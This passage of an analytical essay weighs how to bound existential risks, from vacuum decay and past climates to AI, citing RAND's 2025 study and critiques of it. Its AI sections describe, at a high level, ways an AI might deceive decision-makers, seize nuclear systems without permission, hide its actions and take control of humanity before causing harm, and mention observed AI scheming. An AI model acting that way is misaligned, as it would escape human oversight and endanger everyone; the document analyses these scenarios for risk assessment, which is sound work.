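Nobody lives on a planet that cosmic rays have destroyed. Even if they had destroyed 99 of every 100 planets before intelligent life could evolve, every astronomer would live on one of the others and find that it had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *Nature* in 2005 that the Earth's long survival therefore doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare. This is an *observer-selection effect*. (Some philosophers disagree, on the grounds that we are more likely to exist at all if catastrophes are rare.)

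The effect is especially troublesome for *vacuum decay*. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees showed in 1983 that natural collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us were far more likely to have caused this than any foreseeable collider, but we would not be here to notice if one of them had.

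Tegmark and Bostrom used the dates when planets form as evidence of how often catastrophes happen, because even survivors would see different dates if catastrophes were common. Suppose catastrophes strike any given place about once every billion years. If one planet forms two billion years later than another, the place where it forms must go two billion more years without a catastrophe before observers evolve, so it is only about 14 per cent as likely to produce them. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed when the universe was about nine billion years old, which seems to be later than the average rocky planet and would be surprising if catastrophes were frequent.

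They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. Colliders make far fewer of these collisions than nature does. If nature makes at least a thousand times as many, their limit for colliders is 1 in a trillion (10<sup>−12</sup>) per year. With 6 billion people, this is less than one expected death per century, which easily passes the test that 120 expected deaths failed. The limit is still a thousand times Kent's stricter figure of 10<sup>−15</sup>.

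The argument from formation dates applies most directly to a danger like vacuum decay, which could have struck before the Earth formed. If a danger can destroy only planets that have already formed, old and young planets face the same risk while life evolves, so their formation dates are not evidence about it. Distant stars are better evidence for dangers of that kind, because astronomers would still be here to notice if white dwarfs were missing.

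Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that observer selection probably doesn't undermine their limits on the risk of natural extinction. If species like ours usually died out quickly, most observers would belong to young species, so a species that is 200,000 years old would be unusual, unless intelligent beings always need about that long to start studying their own past.

### Past hot climates

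About 50 million years ago, the Earth was at least 10°C hotter than in the nineteenth century, with more than 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide in the air. Mammals flourished, including early primates. A large release of carbon about 56 million years ago had warmed the planet by around 5°C within several thousand years. Many species on the deep sea floor died out, but most land mammals survived. Halstead uses past hot climates as part of his case that warming is very unlikely to cause extinction.

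This argument also doesn't depend on the mechanism, because even feedbacks we haven't identified didn't make the Earth uninhabitable in those conditions. Anyone who defends a higher estimate therefore has to point to something different about the present.

Life's survival through past hot periods may be a weak guide to present risk for several reasons. People are releasing carbon roughly ten times as fast as nature did 56 million years ago, which gives species less time to move or adapt. The Sun is also about half a per cent brighter than it was then, which makes a runaway greenhouse effect slightly more likely. Observer selection matters too, since we could not be here to study the record if an earlier hot period had boiled the oceans. The full record is also less reassuring. About 252 million years ago, warming of around 10°C accompanied the end-Permian extinction, in which most marine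 species disappeared. Volcanic gases and loss of oxygen from the sea also played a part, so we can't blame heat alone, but an analyst who cites only the hot periods that animals survived is selecting favourable cases.

Past climates are good evidence that several degrees of warming would leave parts of the Earth habitable for mammals. But this evidence doesn't limit the indirect risks through war and farming, which Halstead himself considers more dangerous.

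### Which hazards have a comparable record

Every argument from the record of past exposures assumes that the new exposure resembles the old ones in every way that affects the harm. This is difficult to check without some idea of the mechanism. For example, cosmic-ray collisions and collider collisions seem equivalent until someone imagines a collision product that is dangerous only at rest. Then the speed of the products becomes the most important difference. So even a limit that doesn't require a list of mechanisms depends on someone having thought about which differences could matter.

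Colliders come closest to meeting the condition. Similar collisions occur naturally over a wide range of energies, in bodies as different as the Moon and a neutron star, and physicists have studied the main known difference between natural and collider collisions for years. Natural pandemics meet the condition less well than they used to. Our ancestors survived every disease they met, but they lived in scattered groups, and an infection can now cross the world in a day. On the other hand, we now have vaccines and a much larger population.

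For nuclear weapons, the answer depends on which harm is considered. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests without igniting the atmosphere, which is direct evidence against that danger. But the tests took place over decades, mostly in deserts, underground or on remote islands, so they show very little about the smoke from hundreds of cities burning in the same week. The absence of nuclear war since the Second World War is also weak evidence that such a war is unlikely, because by the formula above, about 80 years without one can't exclude an annual probability of nearly 4 per cent.

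Engineered pathogens fail the condition more completely, because an engineer may be trying to combine properties that never occurred together in nature. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits give no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as biological warfare, nuclear warfare and man-made climate change.

AI has no natural record, and the record of past systems covers a changing technology. If a million people used one model for a year without a catastrophe, that record could support a limit on the risk from a later model only if the later model had similar abilities, access to the world and users. If the earlier model could not have caused a catastrophe, its record would be clean whether or not a more capable successor is dangerous.

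## Hazards that involve intelligent adversaries

The Earth's survival is good evidence about the danger from cosmic rays, partly because they strike at random and so have hit both weak and strong targets. Someone trying to cause a catastrophe would choose a weak target. They could also look for a pathway that nobody has listed, combine several pathways, or change plans after meeting a defence.

AI could be the adversary or an adversary's tool. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates accidents and misuse from scenarios in which AI systems adopt goals that conflict with human interests, because the two groups depend on different assumptions about what AI can do. A terrorist might get dangerous help from a system with no goals of its own, but a system acting against everyone would probably have to be far more capable.

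### When an agent chooses the pathway

Suppose one of a building's 100 doors is unlocked. A sleepwalker who tries one door at random has a 1 in 100 chance of getting in. A burglar who can try every door will always get in, even though the average door is equally secure in both cases.

For a single attempt, let c<sub>i</sub> be the probability that someone takes pathway i, and s<sub>i</sub> the probability that it works if they do. Then

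**P(success) = c<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub>s<sub>3</sub> + …**

The sleepwalker's choice doesn't depend on which door is unlocked, so the result is the average of the s values. A well-informed burglar chooses the pathway with the highest s, so the result is that highest value.

Defences are also less effective against an adversary who can choose between plans. Suppose three natural disasters have probabilities of 5, 4 and 1 in 1,000. Preventing the most likely one halves their sum, from 10 to 5 in 1,000. Now suppose these are instead the chances of success for three plans, and an adversary can try only one. They will choose the first. If we block it, they will switch to the second, so the risk falls by only a fifth, from 5 to 4 in 1,000.

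Aircraft hijacking is an example. Before September 2001, American airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had mostly wanted money, publicity or a flight to another country. The attackers of 11 September wanted to fly the planes into buildings, and cooperating made that easier. Airlines then fitted cockpit doors that were very hard to force open from outside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Statistics on past hijackings would have been a poor guide to either attack.

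An adversary makes the biggest difference to mechanisms that would rarely start by accident. Suppose that, after a long search, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that hazard H has a lethal unlisted mechanism. If only an accident could trigger it, and the chance of that happening this century is 1 in 10,000, the residual probability, P(U), is 1 in 10 million. If there is instead a 1 in 10 chance that somebody would discover it and trigger it on purpose, P(U) is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times as high.

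For human adversaries, 1 in 10 is probably much too high. Very few people want to end humanity, and those who do would need to find the mechanism, acquire the means and avoid arrest. Defenders can think too, as passengers did on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September when they heard about the other attacks by phone and fought back that morning.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all.

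They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change because people often see them as existential risks. For each one they asked whether AI could use it to kill everyone, leaving aside whether AI would try. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. They gave no probabilities. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and the team doubted that such figures help policymakers.

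The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study, which considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear attack. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of nuclear weapons systems without permission. The team's main finding applies to all three. They judged that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive.

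The analysts estimated how much harm the whole arsenal could do, so they didn't have to guess which targets an AI would choose. This is a good way to analyse an adversary, because the conclusion would still hold for one much cleverer than the analysts, as long as the damage estimate is right and nobody builds a far larger arsenal.

The team were less certain about pathogens. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an adversary would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

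They found that people could survive ordinary warming, even if AI sped it up, by moving as far as the poles if necessary. But they concluded that deliberate *geoengineering*, or large-scale interference with the climate, could make the whole planet uninhabitable through mass production of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, although they found it unclear what part AI would play.

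The hypothesis held up well in only one of the three scenarios. Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, fairly describes the obstacles the team found. But the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to its probability when an agent is trying to do it. Climbing Everest is hard, for example, but hundreds of people are determined enough to do it every year.

The team also recognised that a capable adversary might use several methods together, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. They added that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The three findings each cover a single method, so they do not rule out the risk from combinations. Futerman found the same gap in separate studies of pandemics and climate change, but an adversary could create the combination on purpose rather than by chance.

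### Four capabilities

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

They thought the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

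If every pathway to extinction has these four requirements, that finding is more useful than the findings on the three scenarios, because it also covers pathways nobody has listed. The risk of extinction from AI could then be no higher than the probability that AI meets the least likely requirement. But the team identified the requirements by studying three scenarios, and an unlisted pathway may not share them.

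The first requirement is the easiest to question. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that catastrophic risk doesn't depend on hostility or intent to harm, since a system could cause damage by effectively pursuing a badly specified goal. They list relevant properties, including autonomy, access and persistence, but decline to treat the list as a checklist. For example, a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user, who would supply the objective. The RAND team would reply that none of their three scenarios could happen by accident. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that no accident could cause human extinction.

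Multiplying the probabilities of the four capabilities as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because a system that could take control of physical infrastructure would probably be good at deception too, and it could work towards whatever it still lacked. If each capability has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If the first has a 10 per cent chance and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance given those before it, the chance of all four is 1 in 80.

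Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He noted that developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed that it could scheme and deceive.

Evidence from 2026 bears on some of these capabilities more than others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic researchers that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but the warning concerns future systems and doesn't show what present ones can do. Sienicki and Sienicki cite that year's International AI Safety Report for the limits of current systems on long, complex tasks, but developers have released more capable systems than those the report assessed. AI systems now carry out longer tasks with less supervision than they did when RAND published its study, so deceiving people and acting through computer networks look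 less remote. Running power stations, chip factories and repairs without people would also require robots and supply chains, and there is much less sign of that. None of this evidence shows whether a future system would have extinction as its objective.

### Control first, means later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce risks like these, thinks the RAND team should have started with how an AI could take power. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. An AI, or a group of people using one, could first take control of humanity and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

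The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led to the surrender of a country of 9 million, or about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory also expects an AI to rely on softer methods, such as spreading persuasive stories or paying people to work for it.

The Dutch example supports the claim that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. It is less helpful for judging whether the loss of control would last. The Netherlands was free again within five years because other countries defeated Germany. Humanity as a whole would have no allies to rescue it, but an AI would also have to subdue every country, which Germany never did.

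The criticism matters because the difficulty of killing everyone depends on whether humans are still in control when the attack begins. Vermeer and his colleagues imagined survivors who hide, adapt and defend themselves. Suppose direct extinction is impossible while humans remain in control, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they lose control this century and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if they do. The risk of extinction this way is then 1 in 1,000, and a study of direct attacks would miss all of it. A permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but RAND's definition excluded that.

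The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields, and considers it unwise to predict what something vastly smarter than the analysts would do. One reader replied in the comments that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should first give a strategy the AI could use. The reader added that RAND had deliberately restricted its study to methods of extinction, so bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question.

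The Observatory answered that loss of control does make killing everyone easier, since whoever controls a population can order some people to act against others, and that there would be no hurry. This convincingly explains what could happen after control is lost, but the reader had asked for a working strategy, and the hard part of this strategy is getting control. The Observatory gave examples of methods, such as manipulating the media, but didn't show that they would be enough. It conceded that the scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

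A reader can reasonably demand a strategy from someone who claims that extinction is likely. The demand goes too far when the analyst claims that extinction is almost impossible, because someone can doubt that claim without being able to describe a strategy. RAND's hypothesis also concerned only what people can describe, so even if every test had supported it, strategies that no one can describe could still have existed.

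### The chess analogy

People who worry about AI often say that we don't need to know how it would defeat us. Someone playing a much stronger chess player can confidently expect to lose without predicting a single move. If they could predict all of their opponent's moves, they would be just as strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this chess analogy for many years.

This expectation is well founded in chess. The *Elo system* gives players ratings based on their past results, and if one player's rating is D points higher, their expected score is

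**1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)**

In chess's Elo rating system, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead about 0.99. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics, so its prediction of the outcome doesn't depend on the mechanism by which the stronger player wins.

The ratings come from very many games, all with the same rules and starting position. No such record exists for AI against humanity, so nobody can give a value for D. The two sides would also start with unequal forces, since humans begin with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies, as well as the computers the AI runs on. Even the best chess program would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns.

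In some games, extra intelligence soon stops helping. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent because the rules allow no way to force a win. Sceptics about AI risk argue that intelligence is similarly limited in the real world, because any intelligence needs energy and materials, has to wait for physical processes to finish, and must reach the people it wants to kill. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a system may excel at science or mathematics and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it.

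Humanity's record with other species gives more support to the fear of losing control to a more intelligent adversary than to the fear of quick extinction. Humans are far more intelligent than rats and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, but cities are still full of rats. We have deliberately eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and rinderpest, and each took decades. Exterminating a numerous and widespread species is therefore difficult even with an enormous advantage. But rats have no influence over how humans use the planet, and we have wiped out many rarer species without trying to.

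The chess analogy also skips some steps, because it helps only with estimating the chance of losing once a contest has begun. ControlAI's campaign page *Extinction from AI* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform any human, company or nation at any task, and concludes that humans would most likely lose any competition against it. That conclusion follows almost by definition. The open questions are whether anyone will build such a system, whether it will compete with us, and whether losing would mean extinction.

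Physical limits apply to every adversary, and RAND's finding on nuclear weapons shows how useful that can be. But they don't settle the question either, because RAND's finding on geoengineering suggests that the laws of nature allow human extinction by at least one route. A sceptic therefore has to argue that no adversary could get the means. Some of Vermeer's recommendations would help with that. He calls for fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which make extinction harder without requiring anyone to predict an adversary's moves.

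### Two maps of AI pathways

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) agrees with sceptics that accounts of extinction from AI are often vague. He wants step-by-step descriptions of how present systems could come to threaten humanity. He selects six risks that the literature commonly discusses: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, he draws a flowchart of one example scenario, from hazard to harm.

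Chin takes his risks from the literature, so any risk missing there is also missing from his list. He studies catastrophes in general, which may mean several million deaths, and treats existential ones as a subset. His flowcharts describe possible sequences of events and are not meant to yield probabilities. They show where a safeguard could interrupt a scenario, but an adversary blocked by the safeguard may take a route that isn't on the chart.

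His other method is more useful for finding gaps. He classifies each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether humans or AI cause it, and whether it comes from one system or several interacting ones. Six of the dimensions have two options and one has three, giving 192 combinations. Six risks can't illustrate all of these well, even though some cover several. An analyst could go through the remaining combinations and ask what a catastrophe of each type would look like. Many would be empty or uninteresting, and the method can't suggest a dimension that nobody has thought of, but it is more systematic than rereading the same papers.

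Sienicki and Sienicki divide the outcomes instead. They count human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential, where *disempowerment* means that humans lose meaningful influence over the future. Let X be any of these outcomes, and C a disaster caused by AI on the scale of civilisation. Then

**P(X) = P(X and C) + P(X and not C)**

The first term is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the probability that it leads to X. The second covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster. For example, institutions might hand over one decision after another to AI because each handover seems sensible, until people can no longer realistically take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who leaves out the second term must explicitly assume that it is zero.

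Suppose C has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and a 1 per cent chance of leading to X if it does. The first term is then 1 in 10,000. If gradual disempowerment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without C, the total is 11 in 10,000, and an analyst who began by listing disasters would miss ten-elevenths of the risk.

P(X and not C) differs from P(U), the probability of catastrophe by unlisted pathways only, because gradual disempowerment is already on many lists, including Chin's, and an undiscovered mechanism might well involve a disaster. The formula covers every scenario, as a table with a row for "other" scenarios does, but Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for either term. They describe their pathways as illustrative and stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for a whole pathway.

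### Engineered pandemics and withheld findings

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century, one of the highest estimates for any hazard. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism. He thinks Ord gives too little evidence that such a pandemic could kill everyone or end civilisation permanently. Isolated groups would be hard to infect, and few people have both the skill to make such a disease and the wish to use it. Laboratory accidents and cheaper biotechnology, which Ord discusses, are good reasons to expect worse pandemics, but they don't fully explain how one could cause extinction.

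These are strong reasons to doubt a figure as high as 1 in 30, but weaker reasons to accept one close to zero, because people may have withheld the missing details on purpose. A biologist who discovered how to make a disease much more dangerous would have a good reason not to publish the method. So would anyone who thought of a working strategy for a hostile AI, which makes it harder to satisfy the reader who asked the Observatory for such a strategy.

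Withholding findings lowers the public's detection power (its chance of hearing about a mechanism that exists) much more for weapons than for natural mechanisms. Suppose researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a lethal mechanism if there is one. They publish it nine times in ten if only nature could set it off, because a warning might help, but only one time in ten if somebody could use it as a weapon. The public's detection power is then 0.81 for the natural mechanism and 0.09 for the weapon. If each had a 1 per cent chance of existing before the search, hearing nothing should lower that to about 0.2 per cent for the natural mechanism, but only to 0.9 per cent for the weapon.

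This is no reason to raise an estimate of the risk. Silence about a weapon is still very slight evidence that the weapon doesn't exist, and people could use the claim that "they must be hiding it" to support any fear.

A specialist may also say that they know of a dangerous mechanism but refuse to describe it. How seriously an outsider should take this depends on how often people make such claims when they are mistaken or exaggerating. If specialists are ten times as likely to make the claim when the mechanism is real as when it is not, hearing it should raise an outsider's credence from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they are almost as likely to make it either way, the credence should hardly change. Five specialists who all heard about the mechanism from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one.

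One partial solution is to let a small group of trusted reviewers examine the details in private and publish only their conclusion, as governments sometimes do with weapons research. Outsiders then have to judge the reviewers instead of the mechanism. They can ask whether the group included people who doubted the danger, and whether any member would have lost money or influence by reaching a different conclusion.

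## Prior probabilities and the burden of proof

If a specialist's claim to know of a secret lethal mechanism raises one outsider's credence from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, the same claim should raise another's from 1 in a million to only 1 in 100,000. Both outsiders have reasoned correctly, but their credences now differ by a factor of about 9,000.

Statisticians call a starting credence a *prior*. The rule both outsiders followed is

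**odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence**

where the strength is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true. Enough strong evidence will bring people with different priors together. But when nobody has described a mechanism, there is little evidence to multiply by, so arguments about the total risk tend to become arguments about priors. The forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes this happening with AI. Some people seem to start near 50 per cent and want evidence before they will go lower, while others start low and want evidence before they will go higher.

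### Thorstad's case for starting low

David Thorstad, who disputes Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, often repeats the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the hosts asked him what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just means that it is implausible, and admitted that this mostly takes the argument back to prior probabilities.

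He finds human extinction implausible because many species last for millions of years, and humans are numerous, spread out and able to make vaccines. He can name only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, an essay on Ord's estimates, Thorstad (2023) also thinks people forget how small a probability can be. He writes that the probability of an existential catastrophe from a given cause can be 1 in 100, but can also be 10<sup>−20</sup> or 10<sup>−50</sup>. He says most events pose a risk at the bottom of this range, so anyone who proposes 1 in 10,000 needs to give readers a solid argument.

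Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. Pierson and Gibert recall that Thorstad was reluctant to give a figure but said elsewhere that his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or around 1 in 600. That is far too high to call negligible, so someone can accept much of Thorstad's criticism of Ord and still think the total risk matters a great deal.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

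Thorstad mainly argues against longtermism, the view that our most important effects are on the distant future. If existential risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now would not secure a vast future. Longtermists who think present risk is high therefore tend to rely on the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will later fall very low.

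Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that some defenders of the hypothesis don't show that it is plausible, but give it a "nontrivial" probability such as 1 per cent and point out that even this makes the expected value of the future enormous. He calls this the *nontrivial probability gambit*. One of his examples is a blogger who gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people.

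Thorstad answers with the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. People can invent such futures endlessly, and no two of them can both come true, so most must have tiny probabilities. He thinks the time of perils should also get a tiny probability unless there is a real argument for it, because it combines several strong claims. Risk has to be very high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

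He also warns that repeating the gambit sharply reduces the expected benefit. Bostrom's conservative estimate of the number of future lives was 10<sup>16</sup>. If the argument for protecting them depends on three independent claims with a 1 per cent chance each, the expected number falls to 10<sup>10</sup>, which is not much more than the number of people alive today.

### Chappell's reply

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad accuses, replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that he had not been arguing for 1 per cent. He was arguing against what he calls the *best model fallacy*, which is to calculate the stakes from the most credible model alone. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that preventing extinction would save 10 billion lives, and gives the other 1 per cent to Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>. The expected number is about 10<sup>14</sup>, or 10,000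 times what the best model implies. Showing that the stakes are low therefore requires showing that the high-stakes model has a negligible probability, not just that it is probably wrong.

Chappell thinks Thorstad made this mistake in an earlier paper, when he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that the case for reducing existential risk might therefore be weaker. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand expected value, and that he left out a probability on purpose because his arguments didn't support any particular number and readers' priors differ too much.

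Chappell is right about the logic, but another commenter pointed out that it works only if no opposing possibilities cancel out the high-stakes model, and several moderately bad ones could cancel it as well as one terrible one. Chappell had allowed for a single opposing possibility, and he considers the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. The commenter David Mathers gave good reasons to agree with him, noting that far more kinds of future fit the time of perils, and that people generally want to avoid disasters and will work to do so, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

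That still doesn't settle whether the time of perils should get a probability of 1 per cent or one in a trillion. Thorstad says that strong claims should get a trivial probability by default. Chappell replies that people disagree about which claims are strong, and that neither side may treat its own priors as correct just because nobody has refuted them. He finds some of Thorstad's apparent assumptions extremely implausible, such as that humanity won't settle other star systems within two thousand years.

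The burden of proof can't resolve this. It can determine who should offer the next argument, and Chappell sensibly suggests that whoever wants to change the other's mind should do so. If they fail, the listener keeps their prior. After hearing a bad argument for a danger, a person who started at 1 per cent should stay near 1 per cent, and a person who started at 10<sup>−20</sup> should stay near that.

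### How far this applies to mechanisms

Chappell's point about models also applies to risk estimates. Most of the estimated risk can come from a model we think is probably wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments. Other models can't cancel that model's contribution, because probabilities are never negative. Cancelling becomes possible again only when we compare the risk if we act with the risk if we don't, as with the danger of dropping a pencil.

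Thorstad's argument about rival futures applies less well to mechanisms, because they are not mutually exclusive. Smoke and ozone loss could both result from the same nuclear war, so the probability of one does not limit the probability of the other. The time of perils hypothesis also requires all of its parts to be true, while a catastrophe by unlisted pathways, whose probability is P(U), requires only one lethal mechanism to exist and operate.

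His general reasons for doubting extinction still carry over. To kill everyone, a mechanism would have to reach people on remote islands and overcome whatever the survivors do to protect themselves. If those obstacles are nearly insurmountable, P(U) for extinction can be tiny even with thousands of candidate mechanisms. These reasons are much weaker evidence against unrecoverable collapse, which doesn't require reaching everyone.

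### Regression to the inscrutable

Existential-risk researchers worry most about hazards that are difficult to study, such as future AI. Thorstad calls this *regression to the inscrutable*. In a passage that Pierson and Gibert quote, he writes that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". In his view, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war each looked dangerous until researchers examined them. He likens those who move on to hazards that nobody can examine to the boy who cried wolf.

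*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* uses an analogy to explain how a rational person can end up most worried about the hazard they understand least. Suppose a gambler sees two slot machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that always pays. The first has a model number, so the gambler calls the manufacturer and probably learns that it never pays. If so, the gambler should prefer the second machine, which has no markings and so still has a 10 per cent chance, even though they have learned nothing about it.

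This depends on where the 10 per cent came from. One commenter said that about 99 per cent of the many ideas that first strike him as possible threats to humanity later look implausible. If his credence in those falls to 1 per cent and his credence in the rest rises to certainty, his starting credence should be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2 per cent. The post's author replied that 10 per cent was only for the most plausible candidates, and that a danger like the collapse of honeybee populations should usually start below 1 per cent. The author thinks 10 per cent would have been reasonable for overpopulation in the 1960s or 1970s, given how many serious people were worried about it.

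Whether ruling out some hazards should change our view of the others depends on how they are connected. Suppose ten hazards each have a 10 per cent chance of being lethal, meaning able to cause an existential catastrophe, and researchers show that nine are not. The table gives the credence that the tenth is lethal.

| What we believe about the ten hazards | Before (per cent) | After clearing nine (per cent) |
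|---|---|---|
| They are unrelated | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity is equally likely to be fragile (each hazard has a 19 per cent chance of being lethal) or robust (1 per cent) | 10 | 3.5 |
| Exactly one of them is lethal | 10 | 100 |

The slot machines are like the first row. Thorstad's view is closer to the second row, since he thinks ruling out existential risk from the better-understood hazards should lower our estimates for the rest. He told Pierson and Gibert the third kind of reasoning is valid only for someone who already knows the total risk is high, and he doesn't think anyone does.

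Even in the second row, the tenth hazard is the only one left to worry about. So researchers can be right to focus on it even if Thorstad is right that they should worry less than before. How much less depends on what they learned from the other nine. If those hazards were ruled out mainly because people live nearly everywhere, that is also reassuring about a new kind of natural disaster, but less so about an intelligent adversary that could search for survivors.

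### Priors from frequencies

One way to avoid arguing about intuitions is to start from how often something has happened. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Thorstad's essay on a forum for effective altruists, has done this for terrorism, extrapolating from the deaths in past attacks to an attack that kills everyone. A note in the reposted essay calls extinction by terrorist attack "astronomically unlikely on priors".

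The method starts with a list of attacks and the number of people each one killed. The analyst then fits a curve to the *tail*, which shows how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, and extends it to 8 billion deaths. A common choice is a *power law*, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people, given that it kills at least 10, is

**P(at least x deaths) = (10/x)<sup>a</sup>**

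A larger exponent, a, means that attacks become rarer more quickly as the death toll rises. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method and are not Grilo's. They are based on a hypothetical 1,000 attacks in fifty years that each killed at least 10 people, with attacks continuing at the same rate.

| Exponent a | Expected attacks killing 3,000 or more in fifty years | Chance of human extinction in the next century |
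|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 in 320 trillion |

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. One attack of that size would be unsurprising with an exponent of either 1 or 1.4, but the two exponents give chances of extinction that differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Data on the many smaller attacks would help determine the exponent, but they can't show that the same curve continues to an attack more than two million times as deadly as the worst so far. The curve might well fall faster, because a bomb kills only people near it.

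A curve fitted to past attacks might stop applying if attackers used a new kind of weapon. An analyst in 1930 could have fitted a curve to the largest explosions people had set off, but those explosions were chemical, so the data contained no information about fission or fusion. One of the biggest destroyed much of Halifax, Canada, in 1917, when a munitions ship accidentally blew up with a force of about 3,000 tons of TNT. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was about 5,000 times as powerful.

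Similarly, the tail of past terrorist attacks is based on guns, bombs and vehicles. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance that terrorists will cause extinction this century with something that spreads by itself. This would be about 150 times the risk in the middle row. An analyst can neither derive nor refute that estimate from the record of attacks, and so needs a separate prior for new weapons.

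The choice of which past events to count can matter just as much. Thorstad argues that nobody believes one of 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe. The commenter Steven Byrnes replied that we should imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics instead, because some would be far deadlier than COVID-19. Byrnes's comparison is the right one for estimating the risk from natural pandemics in general, but it doesn't establish how often the deadlier ones occur.

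We could also use the track record of the people making the predictions. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the long history of predicting the end of the world is a reason to be sceptical of new predictions. But we could not be here to examine that history unless every past prediction of extinction had failed. We learn more by checking whether the predicted process began, as Thorstad does when he criticises early warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology. If the machines never appeared, the forecasters were wrong about the technology as well as the extinction it was supposed to cause.

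### Two hazards with no known mechanism

Suppose a food company plans to launch a breakfast cereal, and a laboratory plans to release a self-copying organism whose chemistry no natural organism shares. Nobody has described a way for either to cause human extinction. Most people would still worry more about the organism, and several differences could justify this:

- People have eaten thousands of cereals made from similar ingredients, but nobody has released anything like the organism.
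- The cereal reaches only those who eat it, whereas the organism might spread worldwide by itself.
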